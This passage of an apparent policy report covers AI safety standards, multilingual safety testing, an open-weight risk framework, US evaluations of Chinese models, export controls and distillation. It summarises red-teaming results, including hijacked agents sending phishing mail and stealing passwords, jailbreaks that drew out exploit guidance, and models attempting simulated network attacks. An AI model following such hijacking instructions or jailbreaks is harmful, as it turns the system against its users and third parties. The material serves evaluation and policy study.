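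Federal agencies could ask suppliers to meet the standards, and insurers could charge companies that meet them less. American courts might use the standards to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. A foreign company with American customers could face similar claims, and its lawyers might advise it to follow the practices of the six largest American developers.

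Formal adoption would probably take years. ANSI could propose to SC 42 a standard based on the accord, but other countries would have to support it. Getting the standard cited in Europe would be even harder, because it would have to match the AI Act's requirements.

Earlier White House commitments spread partly through diplomacy. Seven American companies made voluntary safety promises to the Biden administration in July 2023, and eight more, including Canada's Cohere, joined that September. *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) shows that the companies meant their promises to last until regulations on much the same issues came into force. In May 2024, 16 companies signed similar commitments at a summit in Seoul, including Mistral, NAVER, G42 and Z.ai, one of China's leading open-model developers.

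Signing did not guarantee that companies would follow through. Wang (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. Some may have had good security that they did not disclose, but outsiders could not check. The new accord's auditors could help if the companies publish the auditors' findings.

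### Lower costs and the risk of dependence

Faveri and colleagues cite a collection of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards, and say that companies are unsure which to follow. A common standard would let a company test a product once and sell it in many countries, which matters most to companies that can't afford a compliance department.

Compatibility saves money too. If ten companies keep incident records in ten different formats, they must translate between 45 pairs of formats to compare them all. With a common format, each company translates only its own. Investigators could also more quickly find a fault that affected several countries.

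The danger is that everyone comes to depend on whoever controls the standard. One mistake could affect every user, and the standard's owner could raise fees, add requirements or stop serving a country. Switching gets more expensive as a company stores years of records in one format, trains its staff and promises customers a particular certificate.

How serious this is depends mainly on what developers could keep if they left. They can copy an open file format and keep developing it without permission, but they cannot replace a certificate that customers accept from only one American auditor. Buyers can reduce the risk by accepting equivalent evidence and recognising auditors in several countries, which would let the Bogotá company change auditors without losing its hotel customers.

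## What a safety standard can miss when its authors work in one place

A file format such as Safetensors works equally well in every country, but a test for harmful answers depends more on its authors, who choose the languages, the sample questions and the definition of harm. If they all work in one place, they may miss problems that people elsewhere would notice immediately.

A standard may lack a test for reasons other than where its authors work. A company may leave out a test that would delay its products, and sometimes nobody knows how to measure a risk well. Location explains a missing test only if authors in another country, with similar interests and methods, would probably have included it.

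### Safeguards in ten languages

The most useful data on language come from government AI safety institutes, which test models together through an international network. In early 2025, institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested whether two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, were as safe in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

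The institutes began with 699 English prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore's institute ran the models, another language model graded the responses, and human annotators checked the grades. A response had to be safe and relevant to count as acceptable.

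On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English ones. The gap was larger for jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response only about half the time. Japanese and Korean have plenty of text online, so a shortage of training data can't be the whole explanation. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in other languages.

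The automated grader was also unreliable. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. It often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The grader accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the user to go ahead. If a standard let companies rely on automated grading alone, some models could pass in Japanese when they should fail.

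These results are only a rough guide. The institutes tested two models, mostly ran each prompt once and had few annotators per language. They also translated existing prompts instead of writing new ones, so a Telugu prompt asked whether someone living in Yokohama was another person's biological parent. Canada's team translated its Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts invalid. Testing with translated prompts can show whether a safeguard works in another language, but it won't uncover harms that the original prompt writers never thought of.

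### Starting from local concerns

Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, argued that most AI testing concentrates on the concerns of North America and Western Europe, according to a Straits Times article on Magzter. In late 2024, IMDA and the auditing firm Humane Intelligence therefore asked participants from nine Asia-Pacific countries what worried them. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* describes how each country's participants chose their three main concerns about bias, and recommends consulting people in each country on what counts as harmful.

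Fifty-four experts in language, sociology and culture then tried to make four models produce stereotypes in English and in their own languages. The models were Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and SEA-LION, which a Singaporean programme developed for Southeast Asian languages. The experts succeeded 1,335 times. More than 300 people joined online, and the organisers confirmed 1,887 of their 3,104 submissions. Campaign Asia reported that 86.1% of the bias incidents took only one prompt. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that more of the successful attempts were in regional languages than in English.

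The participants were trying to make the models fail, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary use. But the exercise is good evidence that local authors change what a test covers. A list of biases from nine Asian countries will include some that an American team would not think to look for.

IMDA repeated the exercise in January 2026 with more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, this time looking for leaks of private data from AI applications. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reported that what works in English does not always work in regional languages, so language can matter for security as well as for culture.

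### Who designs and runs the tests

In July 2025, the safety institutes tested AI agents in nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks of sensitive information. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks, which included phishing and impersonation, and the other 69 came from existing public test sets.

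*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent study of how much influence such contributions bring. It examines what each institute did in the network's three published joint tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya progressed from checking Kiswahili responses to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The lead institutes still set the methods for scoring Kenya's tasks.

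In the test of agents, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, although Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages. The people best able to spot the errors had the least control over the graders, but Adan and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their records whether this division of work caused the errors.

A country's wealth does not fully explain whether it ran the models. Canada is rich and contributed translations and analysis, but there is also no record that it ran a model in any of the three tests. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether Canada or Kenya had wanted a larger role.

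Adan and colleagues also rated how independently the African participants in 12 African evaluation projects could work. Only two projects earned a high rating, and in both the African teams controlled the design and the computing resources. Projects that designed their own tests but relied on outsiders for computing never rated above "partial". This result follows partly from the method, which counts the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. But relying on outsiders for computing still causes practical problems. IrokoBench, a set of tests for African languages, depended on five short-term sources of computing, so its team had no guaranteed way to test new models as they came out.

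### Assumptions about who controls a model

Many safety measures assume that a developer can monitor and withdraw its model, which is impossible once the weights are open. In November 2026, the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai published a framework that tries to remove this assumption.

The framework, by Tse and colleagues, has six stages. A developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, reduces the risk and assigns responsibility for managing it. At each stage, Tse and colleagues look for measures that would stop working after release and suggest replacements.

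| Measure for a model on the developer's servers | Replacement for an open model |
|---|---|
| Check who the users are | Hosting platforms and companies that deploy the model carry out the checks |
| Filter requests and responses | Remove dangerous material before training, and make safety training harder to undo |
| Monitor use for signs of abuse | Track altered versions that people publish, and study abuse of similar closed models |
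| Withdraw a faulty version | Attack and alter the model before release, and open access in steps |

Four dimensions help a developer set the thresholds.

- Deployment environment (E) is where and under what rules people will use the model.
- Threat source (T) is who or what could cause harm, from ordinary users to teams with as much money and skill as the developer.
- Enabling capability (C) is the most dangerous ability that someone could get out of the weights, including by fine-tuning them.
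- Societal resilience (R) is how well a society could withstand the harm and recover.

A model crosses a threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. Deciding whether it has done so takes judgement, since the framework has no formula for combining the four. Resilience also differs between countries, but a developer releases open weights to all of them at once. Singapore might cope easily with a model that could do serious damage to hospitals in a country with few security experts. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society" but don't explain which country's resilience should count.

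After this analysis, the developer assigns the model to a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish a green model, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and must suspend the release of a red one. Tse and colleagues give Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Z.ai first had selected security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

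The framework adapts an earlier one by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that relied on identity checks, filters and control over deployment. Chinese authors had therefore made the same assumption as American ones when they wrote with hosted models in mind, so the framework is not proof that they notice problems American authors miss.

Meta, which has published the weights of many models, is the closest American comparison. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and would stop developing one that uniquely made such an attack possible. Meta would make these decisions before release, so they can work for open models. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in its current Advanced AI Scaling Framework that methods for monitoring open models after release are underdeveloped, a point on which the two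 frameworks agree.

Meta and Z.ai have both been weak on disclosure. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that Meta's framework did not commit it to publishing results, and that Meta had released its most advanced open models without a public assessment against the framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that Z.ai released the model in June 2026 without publishing any results on safeguards or on resistance to hijacking.

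### What the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework leaves out

Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control, out of the risks they analyse because, they argue, no substantial evidence shows that publishing weights makes it worse. They describe the evidence fairly, but this is a weak reason for the omission, because nobody can shut down every copy of an open model that misbehaves. The framework still partly addresses loss of control, since it adopts the earlier document's "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, which include it.

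Z.ai has a commercial interest in how strict the framework is. Three of the framework's eight listed contributors work for the company, which publishes open models and had revenue of $105 million in 2025. A framework that emphasises the benefits of openness and applies only to models near the frontier suits Z.ai. However, the lower danger thresholds that Tse and colleagues propose for open models could delay its releases. An American company that published its best models would face similar incentives, so Z.ai's business explains any leniency better than its location does.

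### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

Moonshot has already used one of the framework's main measures. In July 2026, British and American government testers examined the hacking skills of its Kimi K3 model shortly before the company published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated, undefended company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

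When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

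Removing training material is harder to undo than a filter or a trained refusal, but users can still supply the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool. General programming skill may also be enough for many attacks, which could explain why the score fell so little.

Moonshot, which is outside the Open Secure AI Alliance, gave up some of its model's performance for safety, so good practice can also come from outside US-led bodies. It is less clear whether Moonshot's location affected that choice, because an American developer could have done the same, and the British and American findings on Kimi K3 may have influenced Moonshot.

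### US government tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told the centre to evaluate advanced Chinese models. The centre used 19 benchmarks, some of them private, and reported three main differences in security and political content.

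- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions from an attacker. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
- The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak. The American models answered 8%.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

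The hijacking and jailbreak results would matter to a company in any country. When they came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of one Chinese company's models can't support a conclusion that broad, because foreign AI also includes models from other companies, such as France's Mistral.

Hartford, who develops open models with few restrictions, made the fullest case against CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. *The Demonization of DeepSeek* lists Hartford's four main complaints. CAISI used private benchmarks that outsiders could not check. It compared DeepSeek with no other open models. It treated using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, as equivalent to running the weights locally. It also tested the models for Chinese bias but not for American bias.

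The complaint about open models is wrong, since the comparison included an American one, gpt-oss. But it was the only one, and the 8% figure does not separate its results from those of the closed models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI had run the weights locally, so the test results concern the models themselves and not the app, whatever officials implied about data going to China. A Just Security article defending the evaluations also accepts that people can inspect open weights, fine-tune them and run them entirely on American hardware.

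CAISI has partly answered the complaint about private benchmarks. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Private questions also prevent developers from training a model on the answers. V4 Pro was about two months behind the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, and about eight months behind on CAISI's. But CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. None of this answers Hartford's point about American bias, because CAISI could commit in advance to a one-sided set of political questions.

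The later evaluation of GLM-5.2 also had mixed results. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on the model and none worked, so DeepSeek's weakness is not common to all Chinese models. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

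CAISI made clear that its comparison of safeguards was uneven. It tested the American models with their companies' external filters on, and GLM-5.2 without any, as someone running the weights at home would use it. The results help a buyer choose between the two arrangements, but they cannot show whether American developers are better at training a model to refuse.

A second government's tests support CAISI's technical work. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, as UK AISI had already done with its own short tasks. The two governments described the results in different but compatible ways. Clark (2026), in *Open vs closed gaps; Kimi K3; Demis’ big policy plan*, reported the British finding as a shrinking gap between open and closed models, whereas CAISI stressed that the Chinese model "lags behind the U.S. frontier".

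### Censorship and safety scores

The language of a political test can change its results. In late 2025, CAISI asked another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, politically sensitive questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A test in English alone would have missed most of the problem. American testers found it by testing in Chinese, so a standard's authors can overcome some of the limits of working in one country.

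Political tests often combine refusing to answer, stating something false and taking a side in a dispute, though only a false statement is clearly a factual error. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scored models on ten prompts about Taiwan's sovereignty, and all six Chinese models failed. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both Chinese and English. These scores are good evidence that the models favour Beijing's position. But governments disagree about Taiwan's status, so whether a model passes also depends on the political position of whoever wrote the test.

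Chinese rules raise the same problem. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by Human Rights in China, explains that Chinese law requires AI platforms to build in the party's censorship, including "core socialist values". Özcan and colleagues found that China's 2023 rules for generative AI services focus more on matters such as content control than on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. Under a standard based on these rules, a model's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre could count as safe, although it protects the government and leaves users less informed.

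Censorship can improve a model's score on a safety test. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), a test of whether models help with propaganda campaigns, included 50 factually grounded claims that are critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless political claims but only 18% of those involving claims critical of China. A test that counted every refusal as a success would have given the model a higher score for these refusals. Compliance fell by less than ten percentage points for ten of the 19 models, and Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China.

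It is less clear how much of this censorship downstream developers inherit with the weights. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which suggests that at least some of the bias is in the models themselves. But *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics differed from those of other models, while the answers from a version on Amazon's cloud did not. The comparison models were mostly Western, and the result might have been different with Asian ones.

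A fairer standard would report political results separately from security results. It would also test every model in several languages on topics sensitive to its developer's government, and count refusals, factual errors and one-sided answers separately. Buyers in Brazil or Indonesia could then decide how much weight to give each result.

### Company habits and weak measurement

Some of the failures in these tests have little to do with where the authors work. Warnings misled the automated graders in English too, and privacy safeguards were worse in English than in other languages. More foreign authors would help with choosing local scams for the tests and checking grades in Hindi, but the automated graders also need to improve.

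Company habits explain much of the variation in safety documentation. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Almost all had a model card, but only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable uses. The researchers also searched the cards for safety terms, whose use depended much more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Meta and Google used many such terms, while Qwen used few.

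Model cards from DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI's gpt-oss family ranged from sparse to detailed, so the difference may not be one between American and Chinese companies. The method may also favour American developers, because the search terms came from a US government list of AI risks. A company could test a model carefully but describe the results in other words, or use the listed terms without testing anything. The count also missed Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen, because the model cards do not mention it. Requiring every developer to publish results from the same tests would show more about their safety work than counting words, wherever the requirement was written.

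## What export controls can and cannot do about open models

Unlike voluntary safety standards, export law is binding on American companies and on many foreign companies that use American technology. Cremean (2026) describes export controls as federal rules on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls that matter most for AI, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can require a licence based on what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it or how they will use it.

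BIS has a lot of power over the chips that companies use to train models, but very little over an open model once its weights are public.

### What counts as an export

Shipping a chip to Shanghai is an export, and so is emailing software there or letting people abroad download it. An export can also take place inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China. The rule does not apply if the colleague has US permanent residence or asylum.

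BIS has traditionally treated remote use differently. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a company could let foreigners use commercial software on its American server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download the software or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. BIS also concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power through the cloud was outside its rules, and confirmed this in 2014.

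Export controls generally don't cover published technology either. Software counts as published once the public can get it, for example from a public website, with no restrictions on sharing it further. This exclusion covers textbooks, open-source code and open weights.

The exclusion has both practical and constitutional reasons. Requiring a licence to send someone a file achieves nothing if they can already download it. In addition, a federal appeals court ruled in 2000, after years of lawsuits over encryption software, that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights are a harder case because people neither write nor read them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

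The exclusion has exceptions. In 2020, the Commerce Department stopped applying it to files for 3D-printing guns, so Americans may need a licence to post them online. The department could try the same with the weights of dangerous models, but only for developers subject to US law.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The US government has tried to control weights directly only once. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than almost any model had used by then. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, although the law firm King & Spalding noted an exception for 18 allies and partners.

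BIS chose to control weights because they are the most valuable product of training. Model designs and the supporting code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than the weights. BIS also argued that storing the weights in any foreign country, even a close ally, made theft more likely.

The rule exempted open models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer closed models each time someone published a stronger open model. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out the contradiction in a system that was meant to slow China's AI development but left out models anyone in China could download.

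Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed the control on weights on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

What remains is a set of general powers, which apply very differently to four things that people do with models and chips.

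| Act | Control point | Legal basis | How control fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | The developer, before release | None after release; BIS could try to require a licence beforehand | Foreign developers publish anyway, and nobody can recall the copies |
| Giving foreigners access to a hosted model | The company that runs the model | The 2018 Act, as BIS used it in June 2026, though lawyers dispute this | Nationality is hard to check, and users can switch to an open model |
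| Hosting a Chinese model on a US cloud | The cloud provider | No export rule forbids it; a ban would need other powers | Users run the weights themselves or find a foreign host |
| Renting advanced chips in a third country | The chip seller and the data centre | The November 2026 rule | Customers hide their owners, smuggle chips or use Chinese ones |

### Publishing weights

An American company may need a licence to send unpublished weights privately to a firm on the Entity List, but it generally does not need one to publish the same weights for everyone, including that firm, because US export controls exclude published technology.

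BIS could try to close this gap by ordering a particular company to get a licence before publishing a model. This might work for one release, because only the developer and perhaps a few partners have the weights before publication. But it would not affect Moonshot or Alibaba, which publish from China. Since Chinese companies make most of the popular open models, restricting American releases alone would mainly leave users with fewer alternatives to Chinese ones.

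Allowing a release while keeping it from certain countries would be harder still. Just Security argued that partial limits on open models would probably be porous, and that it would be better to choose how to release each model according to its risks. To enforce such limits, platforms would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, and one approved user could still post a copy elsewhere. NSPC Batten (2025), a student policy group, wants policymakers to look for ways to regulate transfers of model weights, but accepts that it is nearly impossible to show that an exporter knew how someone would use a digital file.

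Open models also improve after release. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compares official releases with versions fine-tuned by others. In every size class, the best fine-tuned versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, and the gains were largest for small models. Regulators who license a model based on its abilities at release could therefore underestimate what people will do with it a year later.

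### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign person inside or outside the United States. Someone had found a jailbreak that, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit one.

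Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) notes that the order also covered the company's foreign employees. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said in a notice that Willison reproduced that it would start restoring access on 1 July. Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter that the department's AI laboratory had tested.

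The department used an "is informed" letter, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). Such a letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without writing a general rule. The process is fast, but other companies get no warning of what might trigger the next letter.

Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legally sound. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when someone abroad sends a model a prompt and gets a reply. Loveless sets out the government's case, which is that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a leading AI model is the kind of technology they are meant to control. This argument is convincing for sending weights abroad but less so for a hosted model, because the user never receives the weights and BIS had long said that remote use of software was not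 an export. The government could argue that a reply explaining how to attack a computer is itself controlled technology, but that would justify blocking only such replies, not harmless ones such as translations and recipes.

The order had immediate effects abroad. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists several releases in the following days. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised that companies in any country could download and run it. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra model as free from the risk of export controls. Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open models to "control their fate".

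Graylin and Rosenwasser call the three releases responses to the order. The advertising clearly was a response, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to train, so the order could have affected only when and how the companies released their models. The order probably did more lasting damage to trust. A hospital in Lisbon that relied on Fable 5 lost access overnight because of a security concern unrelated to the hospital. It could not have lost an open model running on its own computers that way.

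Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that banning foreign nationals would lock most engineers at the leading laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of the technical staff were born abroad. This overstates the problem, since many of those engineers are now citizens or permanent residents. But even a much smaller share could include people a company cannot easily replace.

When Fable 5 returned, export law had in effect become a safety standard, because one government had decided which safeguard was good enough for users everywhere. A developer of open models could not meet a similar demand with a filter, since users can switch it off. The developer would have to change the weights or hold the model back.

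OpenAI faced a similar restriction at about the same time and released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 organisations approved by the White House. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. The administration has not published the framework behind it, so foreign developers cannot tell which abilities the US government considers too dangerous.

### Hosting Chinese models on American clouds

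An American cloud provider that offers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to American customers is importing technology, so export law hardly applies. Z.ai is on the Entity List, which limits what Americans can supply to the company but does not stop them from downloading what it has published. The provider does not normally need a licence to serve the model to customers in most other countries either, because the weights are public.

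The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains why this business is attractive. Any company with servers can offer the same Chinese model, so Amazon, Microsoft and smaller hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks compete on price, pushing it down towards the cost of computing.

The government would need other powers to stop them. Since 2019, the Commerce Department has been able to block technology from countries it considers foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The Treasury could also sanction a developer. But the emergency-powers law behind both options protects trade in information such as books and films, and it is unclear whether that protection covers model weights.

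A ban would have some effect, because banks, government contractors and other cautious companies would obey it. It would do much less to stop a programmer with a copy on a laptop or a hosting company in Singapore. Officials would also have to decide whether the ban covers the many American models built on Chinese ones. Including them would hurt American publishers, but exempting them would let anyone avoid the ban by fine-tuning a Chinese model slightly and renaming it.

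A ban could also make use of these models less safe. For example, a customer who had to leave Microsoft's cloud might run DeepSeek-R1 without Microsoft's content filters. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) therefore recommends that policymakers drop ineffective export controls and focus on the companies that provide access to models, since they are often best placed to act. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban, but argues that open models should still face requirements to reduce foreseeable risks. Putting duties on hosts suits how people use the larger models, which few can run at home, but it would miss most of the small ones.

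### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but until November a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in Malaysia. A Malaysian data centre imported the chips, and the customer used them over the internet. Under opinions the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in 2009 and 2014, the rental was not an export.

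The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to the official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

The rule controls the chips rather than the rental of computing power. A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a lot of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the data centre starts serving such customers only after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence,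 or until mid-February 2027.

Chinese companies renting chips abroad face a limit of 12 million units of total processing performance, which BIS calculates from a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that limit. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, which would come to nearly three times the limit. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips abroad to fine-tune a model or run a modest service, but it would struggle to train a leading open model there legally.

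Data centre operators must find out who their customers really are. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence", which includes checking for indirect ownership. Customers could still get around the rule by renting through a company that hides its owner, or by dividing the work among data centres that each stay below the limit. To prevent the second, BIS adds together sites that are networked to work as one, but operators might keep them separate.

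The case of Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, shows how hard such arrangements are to police. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and the criminal inquiry was still open when the new rule came out.

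US policy has moved in more than one direction. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed companies to apply for licences to sell somewhat less advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200, directly to China. The rule capped shipments of each product to China at half of its sales to American customers and required buyers to prevent unauthorised remote use. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing then discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying H200s in order to build demand for domestic chips. The November rule will matter less if those chips become good enough.

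The rule also burdens countries that are not its target. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because buyers there might pass the chips on. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale. An American cloud provider can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta more easily than an Indonesian competitor can. BIS adopted the rule without asking for comments first, so companies from the five countries can object only now that it is in force.

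### The distillation dispute

American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of building their open models partly by distillation, which means training a model on a strong model's answers. A developer can copy some of the strong model's skill this way without getting its weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic can see traffic on its own servers, so its count of exchanges is probably reliable, but linking an account to a particular company takes more guesswork.

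It is much harder to tell how much the Chinese models gained from distillation. Moonshot still needed its own engineers, data and chips, so distillation cannot explain everything it has achieved. The technique is also common and often legal. DeepSeek published small versions of Qwen and Llama that it trained on R1's answers, and R1's licence lets anyone do the same.

Export law is poorly suited to stopping distillation, which NSPC Batten counts among the activities that fall outside any licensing system. A model's ordinary replies are not controlled technology, and the rules that forbid distillation are mostly in the companies' terms of service. Companies can therefore best stop it at the customer account, by looking for thousands of users sending suspiciously similar prompts. Chinese developers can respond by buying access through resellers or opening new accounts.

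Companies could catch more distillation if they shared information about suspicious accounts, but competitors that cooperate may break antitrust law. The Manhattan Institute reports that the leading American laboratories have asked Congress for legal protection to cooperate on security threats, including distillation. The institute proposes giving this protection only to companies that publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

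The proposal has the advantage of giving developers an American alternative to Chinese models instead of only taking models away. But the laboratories keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation, which publishing the weights would make easier. They may decide that the legal protection is not worth the added risk.

### Proposed limits on Chinese models

Tech Policy Press reports that some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models as retaliation for distillation. American technology companies campaigned against the idea. As of early December 2026, there was no general ban, and private US companies could still download, adapt and host Chinese open models. In November, Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, was still asking whether anyone could implement such a ban.

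Congress has also considered several measures.

- A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley would have banned imports of AI technology from China. It was broad enough that critics feared it would make downloading DeepSeek a crime, and it has not become law.
- A bill from Representative Michael Lawler would extend export controls to remote access by statute. The House has passed it, but the Senate has not. The November rule does part of the same job, though a later administration could withdraw a rule more easily than a law.
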